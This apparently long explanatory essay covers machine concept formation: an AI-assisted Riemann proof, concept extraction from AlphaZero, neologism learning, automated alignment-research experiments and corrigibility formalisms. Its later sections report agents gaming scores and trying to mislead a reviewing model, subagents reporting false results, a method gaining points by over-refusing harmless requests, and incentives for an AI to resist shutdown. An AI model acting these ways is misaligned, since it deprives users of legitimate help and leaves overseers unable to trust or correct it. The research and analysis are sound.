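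In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, a breakdown without outside force. According to Tao, the proof follows one of the approaches experts expected, in which a computer constructs an approximate solution that repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument turns it into an exact one. In both months the AI systems mainly carried out strategies that people already had, whereas for the Riemann hypothesis Alpöge credits Claude with part of the strategy.

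### Can computing power replace concepts?

Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, argues that human mathematics is rich in concepts because human computation is weak, and illustrates this with an imagined machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He defines a concept as anything that reshapes a search. For example, suppose we remove two diagonally opposite corners of a chessboard and ask whether dominoes can cover the other 62 squares. Trying one arrangement after another tells us almost nothing. But each domino covers one dark square and one light one, and the missing corners have the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the remaining 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other.

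A computer doesn't need the colours here, because it can try every arrangement. For a single board, this supports Asvin G.'s argument. But there are infinitely many boards with an even number of squares on each side, so a computer can't try them all and needs a general reason. The Riemann hypothesis is also about infinitely many zeros. Computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion, as Pagel notes, but checking a finite number of zeros can't prove it for all of them.

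A machine can instead search through possible proofs, but their number grows very quickly with length. In Asvin G.'s example, a proof has ten steps with a hundred choices at each, giving 10²⁰ possible paths. A machine a million times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Knowing an intermediate result halfway through would split the search into two searches of five steps each, with 20 billion paths in total, or five billion times fewer. Computing power is therefore a poor substitute for a concept that reveals such a result.

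Training can help much more. If a model has learned to recognize the four most promising choices out of every hundred, it has only about a million paths left to search. Asvin G. calls such a skill an implicit concept because it changes which moves the solver tries first, whereas an explicit concept, such as colouring the board, adds a new move. His argument is easier to defend if it claims only that a machine with enough computing power and good implicit concepts can manage without some explicit ones. This fits what is known of the Riemann proof, since Claude could draw on more number theory than Alpöge had mastered and test a combination quickly.

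Asvin G. also says that current AI systems can't create a new concept while working on a single problem, because their concepts stay fixed during any one episode of reasoning. The way Alpöge and Claude worked casts doubt on this. They worked for about six weeks, and a model that writes Lean can define a term one day and use it the next, so its vocabulary can grow even if its parameters don't change.

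The argument's larger limit is that it applies only to questions somebody has already stated. Asvin G. describes how Gauss counted primes in tables and how Riemann's zeta function then led to questions that are very awkward to ask about primes directly. With enough computing power, a machine could have extended Gauss's tables and noticed that the error stays close to √*x*, which amounts to guessing the Riemann hypothesis. But the tables would have given it no particular reason to define a function of complex numbers and ask where it is zero. Claude started with that function, more than 160 years of work on it, and a formal statement against which Lean could check any finished proof.

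## Chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Mathematicians looking for new concepts in Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis have only the text of the proof, which hardly anyone can follow. A neural network may also have concepts that never appear in its output. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to extract such concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess program, and teach them to top grandmasters.

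### How a network can have a concept that nobody asked for

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the rules but no human games. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible moves and replies, and AlphaZero plays the move that comes out best. Training adjusted the network so that its estimates better matched the results of the search and of the games.

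Nobody trained AlphaZero to recognize an exposed king, but training can create, as a side effect, an internal quantity that tracks king exposure. A player with an exposed king is more likely to lose, so tracking exposure improves the network's estimates of who will win. AlphaZero can't describe this quantity because it outputs only moves and estimates. Similarly, most English speakers say "big red house" rather than "red big house", but few could state the rule.

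*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many familiar chess concepts could be calculated accurately from the network's internal numbers, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

A network may also contain concepts that people lack. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers, or stages of calculation, represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may use concepts of their own, or may just drop information no longer needed to choose a move. To settle this, someone has to find a new concept and show that it is useful.

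### A concept as a direction

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues proposed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters. They published a later version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a list of numbers called activations, and layer 19 produces 16,384 of them. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept. Suppose there were only three activations and the weights were 0, 2 and −1. A position with activations 4, 3 and 1 would score 0 + 6 − 1 = 5, and one with activations 4, 1 and 2 would score 0. If we treat the activations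 as the coordinates of a point, the weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the point lies in that direction. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses any concept that doesn't correspond to such a direction.

The researchers used AlphaZero's search to find the weights without knowing the concept. For each position, the search produces a best line of play and many worse ones. If a concept explains why the search ranks one line best, the positions along that line should show more of the concept than those along a worse line. The researchers looked for weights that give the best line a higher score at every move. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they required a lower score instead.

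Too many lists of weights fit a single comparison, so the researchers added worse lines that branch off from the best one at later moves. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. Among the lists of weights that fit, they chose the one whose absolute values had the smallest sum. This usually leaves most weights at zero and ties the concept to a small part of the network.

They also looked where unfamiliar concepts seemed most likely. They took positions from AlphaZero's games on which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one. A concept that decides such positions probably emerged late in training. The researchers concentrated on layers where activations varied more across AlphaZero's games than across grandmasters' games. At layer 19, for example,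 the activations had a rank of 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human ones.

### Filters for usefulness and novelty

Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues tested whether a concept was useful by trying to teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

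The students trained on a concept's positions improved much more on such positions than the students trained on random ones. After 50 passes through a small set, they played these positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of ordinary training. But they also improved more on random positions, so some of the benefit may have come from studying instructive positions in general, and not from the particular concept. This teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

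To test for novelty, the researchers found the main directions in which activations vary across AlphaZero's games, and separately across human games. They tried to rebuild each concept's weights once with each set, using the same number of directions both times. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error at every number they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of the original ones passed both filters.

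The novelty test is weaker than the usefulness test. The researchers had derived the concepts from AlphaZero's games, so one would expect AlphaZero's directions to fit those concepts better than directions from human games, even if people knew the same ideas. Human games also show only what people have played, and a grandmaster may understand a plan but rarely get a chance to use it.

### Four grandmasters before and after

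The puzzles for the human study were positions in which a concept's weights gave AlphaZero's best line a higher score than a worse line at every step. Researchers randomly divided each concept's puzzles between the first and last phases of the study. The correct answer was the move AlphaZero chose.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play but no description of the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

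| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but if it is calculated across the concepts, it must be at least about 0.3 to fit these results. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

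The larger problem is that the study had no control group for the grandmasters. Some of the student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles before taking the final test. The players may have improved only because they learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that elite players already look for such moves. That is plausible, but the grandmaster whose score rose from zero to five presumably looked for them the first time too. A better design would teach one concept to half of the players and another to the rest, then test everyone on both.

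### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one puzzle, White has to develop a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where Black can drive it away by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, reaching the grandmaster's position except that Black has made an extra pawn move.

That extra move harms Black. A few moves later, White lets Black take the queen and gets only a knight and a bishop for it, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White has no immediate win and keeps developing pieces. White still stands better, because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king vulnerable. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed on its starting square.

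Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near White's own king, which will open the position. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and called the plan "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, often to place pieces better. They admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are old ideas in chess, but their combination surprised the grandmaster. In human terms, this looks more like recombination than a new kind of idea. The players may have learned a skill from the examples without any human or machine being able to define the concept.

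### What chess supplies

AlphaZero is an unusually strong case on the questions about targets and ingredients. Its designers trained it to win, without showing it human games or telling it which concepts to form. People designed the filters and wrote the descriptions, but they didn't choose the concepts by recognizing them from a textbook, as the researchers did with FERMAT and the polyhedron experiment. The evidence for further use is narrower, because the new puzzles the grandmasters solved had been selected with the same weights that defined the concept. The evidence would be more convincing if players used the concepts in tournament games, or if chess writers could explain them to weaker players.

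Verification was fast because chess has a fixed goal and AlphaZero had played millions of games towards it. The method needs AlphaZero's scores at nearly every step, to separate good lines of play from bad ones and to grade both the student's moves and the grandmasters' answers.

The closest equivalent in mathematics would be a system that searches for Lean proofs. Steps that led to a finished proof could serve as the good lines, and abandoned steps as the bad ones. An earlier version of the system could be the student. Researchers could show mathematicians unfinished proofs and test whether they learned to find the system's next step. Testing for novelty would be harder because such systems usually learn from human proofs. Researchers therefore couldn't assume that a concept had arisen independently.

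Even if this worked, it would find concepts for solving stated problems. Mathematicians choosing between two definitions have no equivalent of a won game to show which is better. Researchers could use the system's own preference to decide, but they would then learn from the weights what the system favours, whether or not it is right. Playing games corrected AlphaZero's preferences, but in a science with unsettled terms that correction might take decades, as it did for Copernicus.

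Chess also leaves no room to reframe the problem, because no concept that AlphaZero forms can change what counts as checkmate. By contrast, the mathematicians who argued about polyhedra ended up changing the claim they wanted to prove.

### New words for language models

Language models, unlike AlphaZero, can answer questions about their concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary words will resemble ideas people already have, so a new concept may need a new word. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to add such words to a language model.

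A model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and gave it the embedding of an unrelated existing word. They then trained the model on questions followed by a request for the kind of answer the new word was meant to name, such as a one-sentence answer. Training changed only the new word's embedding, so the embedding had to capture whatever the example answers had in common.

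The researchers tried seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, with 2,100 training examples for each. On average, using the new word moved Gemma 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant, although they hadn't trained it on any definitions. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. Longer descriptions, which another model wrote from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, scored 83% on average. The most common one-word synonyms scored 25%.

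When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word trained on one-sentence answers, it unexpectedly included "lack". They then asked an unmodified Gemma for "a lack answer", and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, based on their own judgement that people wouldn't understand it this way. The concept it expresses, brevity, is a familiar one.

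Another of their words is closer to a concept that people lack. It stands for answers that a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a property that people can't easily see. With the trained word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But the researchers had defined this property by a formula before training, and the word doesn't show people what the answers have in common.

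Schut and colleagues looked in the network for concepts that people didn't know, while Hewitt and colleagues taught a model names for properties the researchers had already chosen. Researchers could combine the methods by finding an unfamiliar direction inside a language model, training a new word to have the same effect, and asking the model to explain the word. They would still have to test whether people who read the explanation can solve problems that a control group can't.

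To build on such a concept, a model would also have to use the new word in its own writing. The model in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments could read the new words but not write them, so it couldn't use one in a definition or a proof.

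## AI agents on alignment research with and without a stated target

AlphaZero could correct its chess concepts because every game ended in a win, a loss or a draw. Some questions in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, have a comparably clear score, but many don't. In the summer of 2026, one group of researchers gave AI agents alignment problems with a score, and another gave them open research questions. Both groups mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so a stronger model can't explain why the agents did much better in one experiment than in the other.

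### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. One was deception, which they define as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. For example, Gemma-2-2B answers "Canberra" when asked directly for the capital of Australia, but it may continue as if Sydney were the capital when the prompt quotes a document that says so and asks for a continuation. They treat the direct answer as evidence of what the model knows, so a continuation that contradicts it counts as deception. Another was sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user believes something else.

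Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are fixed tests with a numerical score. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score of 1 a method had closed:

share closed = (score after − score before)/(1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. For three benchmarks, this means multiplying the shares and taking the cube root. Shares of 80%, 40% and 10% give 32%, while an ordinary average would give 43%. A method that brings no improvement on just one benchmark scores zero overall.

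Four agents first surveyed the literature on each failure. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and received a score from a separate program. Another copy of Claude read the code beforehand and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

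### Large gains on the benchmarks, smaller ones in conversation

The agents improved the scores on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature. The best method, which closed 26% of the gap, also shifted the model's activations away from a sycophantic direction to get cleaner answers to train on.

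The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap. It used pairs of otherwise identical prompts, one containing a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early test on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version.

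Anthropic's summary says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. But Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following got worse for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Their check reliably caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

They also tested some methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios, converses with the trained model and rates its worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. For two failures, they compared methods that ranked differently on the benchmark.

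| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In prompt injection, a model follows an instruction hidden in the data it is processing. The winning method against it did well on both the benchmarks and the conversations. In the conversations, the winning method on deception closed only about 28% of the gap between the untrained model's rating and the best possible one, and did no better than a mid-ranked method. Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations, including the limits of such small models and the possibility that, past a certain point, the benchmarks no longer measure what the conversations test. If the second is right, the agents came close to solving the stated problem but not nearly as close to making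 the model honest.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted a written idea and never saw how it performed. The agents could revise their methods after every score. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so it looks better than it is. For deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85%, an average over several runs, with 20% for people, which is the average of six ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best of those six.

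The experiment does show that agents can test ideas cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference, perhaps because they soon moved to similar methods anyway. Five agents working on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) started from five different human ideas, but the extra variety disappeared within about twenty attempts.

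### Did any agent redefine its failure?

Chen and colleagues report no case in which an agent changed the definition it was given, but agents had no incentive to do so. The instructions defined the failure as a specific behaviour and named the benchmarks. Agents could submit only a trained model for scoring, so one that decided the deception benchmarks measured the wrong thing would have gained nothing by explaining why.

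Even the agents that cheated accepted the score as the goal. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. Others imitated the benchmarks' format or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their plans.

The best agent and the best human researcher came closest to reframing the problem when they diagnosed why models deceive. Both concluded that the model has learned the fact, but pressure changes what it reports. This turns the vague goal of honesty into a more exact one, that the answer should stay the same with and without pressure. Both took the idea from earlier work on training models to answer consistently, so they extended a known concept.

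People had already drawn the important distinctions. For example, Chen and colleagues separated lying under pressure from lying on instruction because a fix for one might not work for the other. They also chose several benchmarks for each failure. When a team of agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there but only 2% on a second, and worsened results on a third.

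In a longer run on ten failures at once, one method scored 48, partly by making the model refuse more harmless requests. The eventual winner scored 22. People had foreseen that a model could look safe by refusing everything and had written a rule against it. Without that rule, the agents would have optimized for a poor definition of safety.

Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title refers to "well-characterized" failures, which better describes what the agents achieved. An earlier experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, has the same limit because its task also had a numerical score. In that experiment, agents outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

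### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional money for experiments, and internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and one of the original paper's authors reviewed the result.

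One question was whether the agent could break down, measure and control a language model's personas (its stable patterns of behaviour) as positions in a "trait space" by changing the model's parameters. For example, one can train a model to be more cheerful and subtract its old parameters from the new ones. The difference is a direction, and adding it to the model's parameters again may make the model more cheerful. The agent had to find out whether such directions are independent, can be combined, and affect behaviour it had not trained.

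The other question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. New data can differ from the data a model was given without making its predictions worse. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy has fallen, without knowing the correct answers for the new data. The method also had to use a property specific to this kind of model. This question is more about reliability than alignment, and is closer to a stated problem because one can test an alarm on data where the answers are known.

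The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and made their results reproducible. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not fix, but this didn't happen. Both reviewers found the first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. When some subagents reported false results, the main agent noticed and kept those results out of the papers.

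Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1.

### Poor judgement and poor execution

Some of the faults were in execution. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the persona paper had no graphs in its main text. The alarm paper described its own method in two incompatible ways, and its agent had reimplemented a competing method even though the original code was public. A checklist or a better harness could probably prevent most of these mistakes, but neither paper would have succeeded even with them corrected.

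The more serious faults came from decisions about what would answer the question. The persona agent needed a good definition of a trait but settled for one that was easy to compute. It chose five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured each mainly by counting words from a list. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that this may be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not anyone has found a useful dimension of personality.

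Africa added in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". The original researchers wanted a space where they could search for and design new personas. The agent mostly described the geometry of the five directions it had picked, and later found in its own test that these directions controlled the model no better than a rival method with the same training budget.

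The alarm agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "proof by example". A few failed attempts don't show that every attempt will fail. The agent also proposed a simpler alarm, but Nguyen considered it a copy of existing work.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later considered decisive, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less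 interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

The agents therefore had access to the information but didn't recognise which criticisms should have made them start again. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. It is also sometimes hard to distinguish from poor execution, since a test that is too small can be a technical mistake or a sign that the agent didn't see how much depended on it.

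### How much two cases can show

Agents that succeeded at half of all such questions would still fail both of two questions one time in four. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less open to a different approach. A software fault repeatedly reset the agents' sessions, and the instructions did not let an agent decide that it had nothing worth publishing.

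Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. They judged that it, too, ran tests that were too small and contributed nothing new, although it found better real-world data. The failures are therefore less likely to be due to one model or harness. They plan to test newer models on more papers, and the results could change quickly.

The contrast with the August study fits the idea that agents need a stated target but doesn't prove it. Chen and colleagues asked for an improvement over an untrained model, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper worthy of a top conference. The August agents also got a numerical score after each attempt and could learn from many attempts, whereas the July agents mostly got the same verdict repeatedly. The alarm question would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could give one group of agents the question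 as it stands, give another group fixed data sets and a score, and have the same experts judge both.

### Can experts agree on the quality of a conceptual argument?

If experts could grade conceptual work consistently, developers could use their grades in place of a benchmark. Decision theory, which alignment researchers use to think about how AI systems should choose, shows why this is difficult. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem, where you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But the money is already in place when you choose,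 so taking both always gives you $1,000 more than taking only the closed box.

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a set of questions about problems like this one. Some have an undisputed answer, such as what a particular theory recommends. Others measure which view a model takes where decision theorists disagree. Models that did better on the undisputed questions tended to favour evidential decision theory, which recommends taking only the closed box. This does not show that the theory is right, because researchers can score only the questions with accepted answers.

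In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), people rated how strongly a critique counts against a stated position. When several raters judged the same critiques, their final ratings differed from the average by only about 0.04 to 0.07 on the dataset's own measure. Raters sometimes agreed on how strong a critique was but disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. So at least part of conceptual work can be scored before anyone settles the underlying question. The best language models did this task nearly as well as experts.

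The raters' first judgements sometimes differed widely, most often because they understood the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how detailed a critique must be to refute a position. Concept formation is supposed to settle such disagreements about what the question means and what counts as an answer. These disagreements may well be more common for arguments about terms that nobody has defined.

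Whole papers are harder to grade than single critiques. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Their study doesn't show whether AI reviewers would do better, because both papers it tested them on were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

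Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the graders are right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Graders who share a mistaken assumption will agree, as Einstein and Grossmann did about flat space in 1913. Africa and Nguyen could see what was wrong with the agents' papers partly because they had spent months on the same questions. A concept that nobody has worked with yet has no such reviewers.

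## Plans to automate the parts of alignment that lack settled concepts

AI companies plan to give much of their alignment research to AI systems within a few years. Some of this research is conceptually immature, meaning that its central terms have no agreed definition, so nobody can yet check a proposed answer. A plan to automate it needs a way to get these definitions, from people or machines.

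### What the plans leave to people

In October 2025 Sam Altman described OpenAI's progress towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The Information attributes the more specific date of March 2028 to Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

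OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) says the company has reached the first goal, a research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such tasks are stated problems. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every workday of a human researcher, but people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

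OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work. High-level planning, which includes deciding what to work on, made up a minimal share of that output. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company expects that an automated researcher could do alignment research, but it doesn't say which parts, or who would settle the unclear terms.

In Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment research, people did the conceptual work beforehand. They defined the ten failures that agents reduced in the August study. In the earlier weak-to-strong experiment, the agents tried to raise a measure called performance gap recovered, which human researchers had introduced in 2023. Suppose a weak model scores 60 on a test, and a strong model scores 80 after training on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75 after training only on the weak model's answers,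 it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al.) describes the general plan behind such work. Developers first build agents that can run experiments, and confirm that these agents aren't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The agents then help to align a slightly more capable generation and to estimate how likely it is to scheme. That generation does the same for the next one, and people hand over more of the work each time. In the later stages the agents also propose new research paradigms and new measures, while people evaluate the results much as a funding body evaluates grants. The agents would therefore be forming new concepts at the stage when people are least able to check them.

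### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

An AI system is corrigible if it would let its developers change it or switch it off, and would not deceive them to avoid this. But a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off.

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong tried to define part of this property mathematically. Their agent had a shutdown button and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it chose whatever it expected to give the highest number. They wanted it to do its normal job until somebody pressed the button and then shut down, without trying to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted any system it built to obey the button.

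One proposal, which Armstrong had developed, was to compensate the agent for being switched off. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets its normal utility, *N*. If somebody does, it gets a utility for shutting down, *S*, plus a compensation:

compensation = (expected *N* if nobody presses) − (expected *S* if somebody presses)

Suppose an agent runs a factory and gets one point for each machine it makes. It expects to make 100 machines if it keeps running, and it gets 10 points for shutting down properly when someone presses its shutdown button. Without compensation, it would lose 90 points if the button were pressed, so it would try to prevent that. If it gets 90 points as compensation, it expects 100 points either way and has no reason to interfere.

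The agent also has no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the button uses the resources for one machine, the agent expects 99 points with maintenance and 100 without, so it lets the button fail. For the same reason, it would build a new system without a button if that took slightly fewer resources.

This version of the rule has a second fault. Suppose the factory will make 150 machines if orders are good and 50 if they are poor, with equal probability. If the agent arranges for somebody to press the button whenever orders are poor, an unpressed button means that orders are good. The expected *N* in the formula then rises from 100 to 150, and so does the agent's total in both cases. This gives the agent a reason to get itself switched off. Basing the compensation on what the agent would have made in the same circumstances without the press, which is 50 machines when orders are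 poor, fixes this fault but not the first.

Soares and his colleagues concluded that nobody had shown that any of the proposals met all their requirements. In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, the alignment researcher tsvibt (2023) complains more generally that a utility function captures only some of what people want from corrigibility, and that other technical replacements capture only a different part.

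The informal descriptions of corrigibility don't settle the matter either. tsvibt quotes one in which the agent reasons as if from its programmers' point of view, seeing itself as incomplete and possibly flawed. In another, the agent treats corrections from a person as if they were its own. Suppose an operator is about to turn off a safeguard because she misread a report. An agent that only obeys the button would let her, while one that treats her as part of itself might point out the mistake, as people do when they check their own reasoning. Researchers would need to agree on how hard the agent may argue without manipulating her, and on other cases like this, before they could say whether a given system was corrigible.

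### What an agent told to "solve corrigibility" could return

An agent might return a trained model that shuts down on request in 99% of tests. The four questions are fairly easy to answer here. The test author gave the agent its target, the training methods probably came from the literature, and the agent chose among the candidates by their scores. People could check whether the result is useful elsewhere by trying the model in new situations, but only in those they think of. The agent would have solved a problem set by the test author, who had already decided what corrigibility meant.

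It might instead return a definition with a proof in Lean. For example, it could define a corrigible agent as one that expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses its button, and prove that the compensated factory agent meets this definition. The proof would be correct, but the agent would still let its button fail. To reject the definition, somebody would have to think of maintenance, which the definition doesn't mention.

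The agent could also claim to prove that no system can have all the properties people want. Such a proof, like the negative answer to the decision problem, would have to cover every possible system, so it would depend heavily on its definitions. People would have to decide whether the goal was impossible or the agent had stated one of the requirements too strongly.

The most interesting possibility is a reframing, in which the agent replaces the question. For example, it might argue that "corrigibility" mixes two properties, not resisting correction and helping people notice when correction is needed, and that each requires its own theory. Records of the agent's work could show whether a person suggested the distinction, how many other distinctions the agent considered, and who rejected them. The ideas behind it would be harder to trace, since current models were probably trained on years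 of online discussion about corrigibility. No record could show whether the distinction would be useful for further work, which is what the developers would most need to know.

### Research that people can test and research they can only argue about

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For some research, they only have to check whether a number went up. For what he calls normal science, they can use experiments or mathematics. For conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, they can only think and argue about the work. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds of alignment research, and more worried about conceptual research, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

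Carlsmith calls research "conceptual" when it can't be tested, which is different from forming new concepts. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test it. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) had drawn a similar line based on method, with conceptual work removing confusion and looking for approaches, applied work testing them, and alignment needing both. Defining corrigibility is conceptual on either account, at least until somebody finds a way to test a definition.

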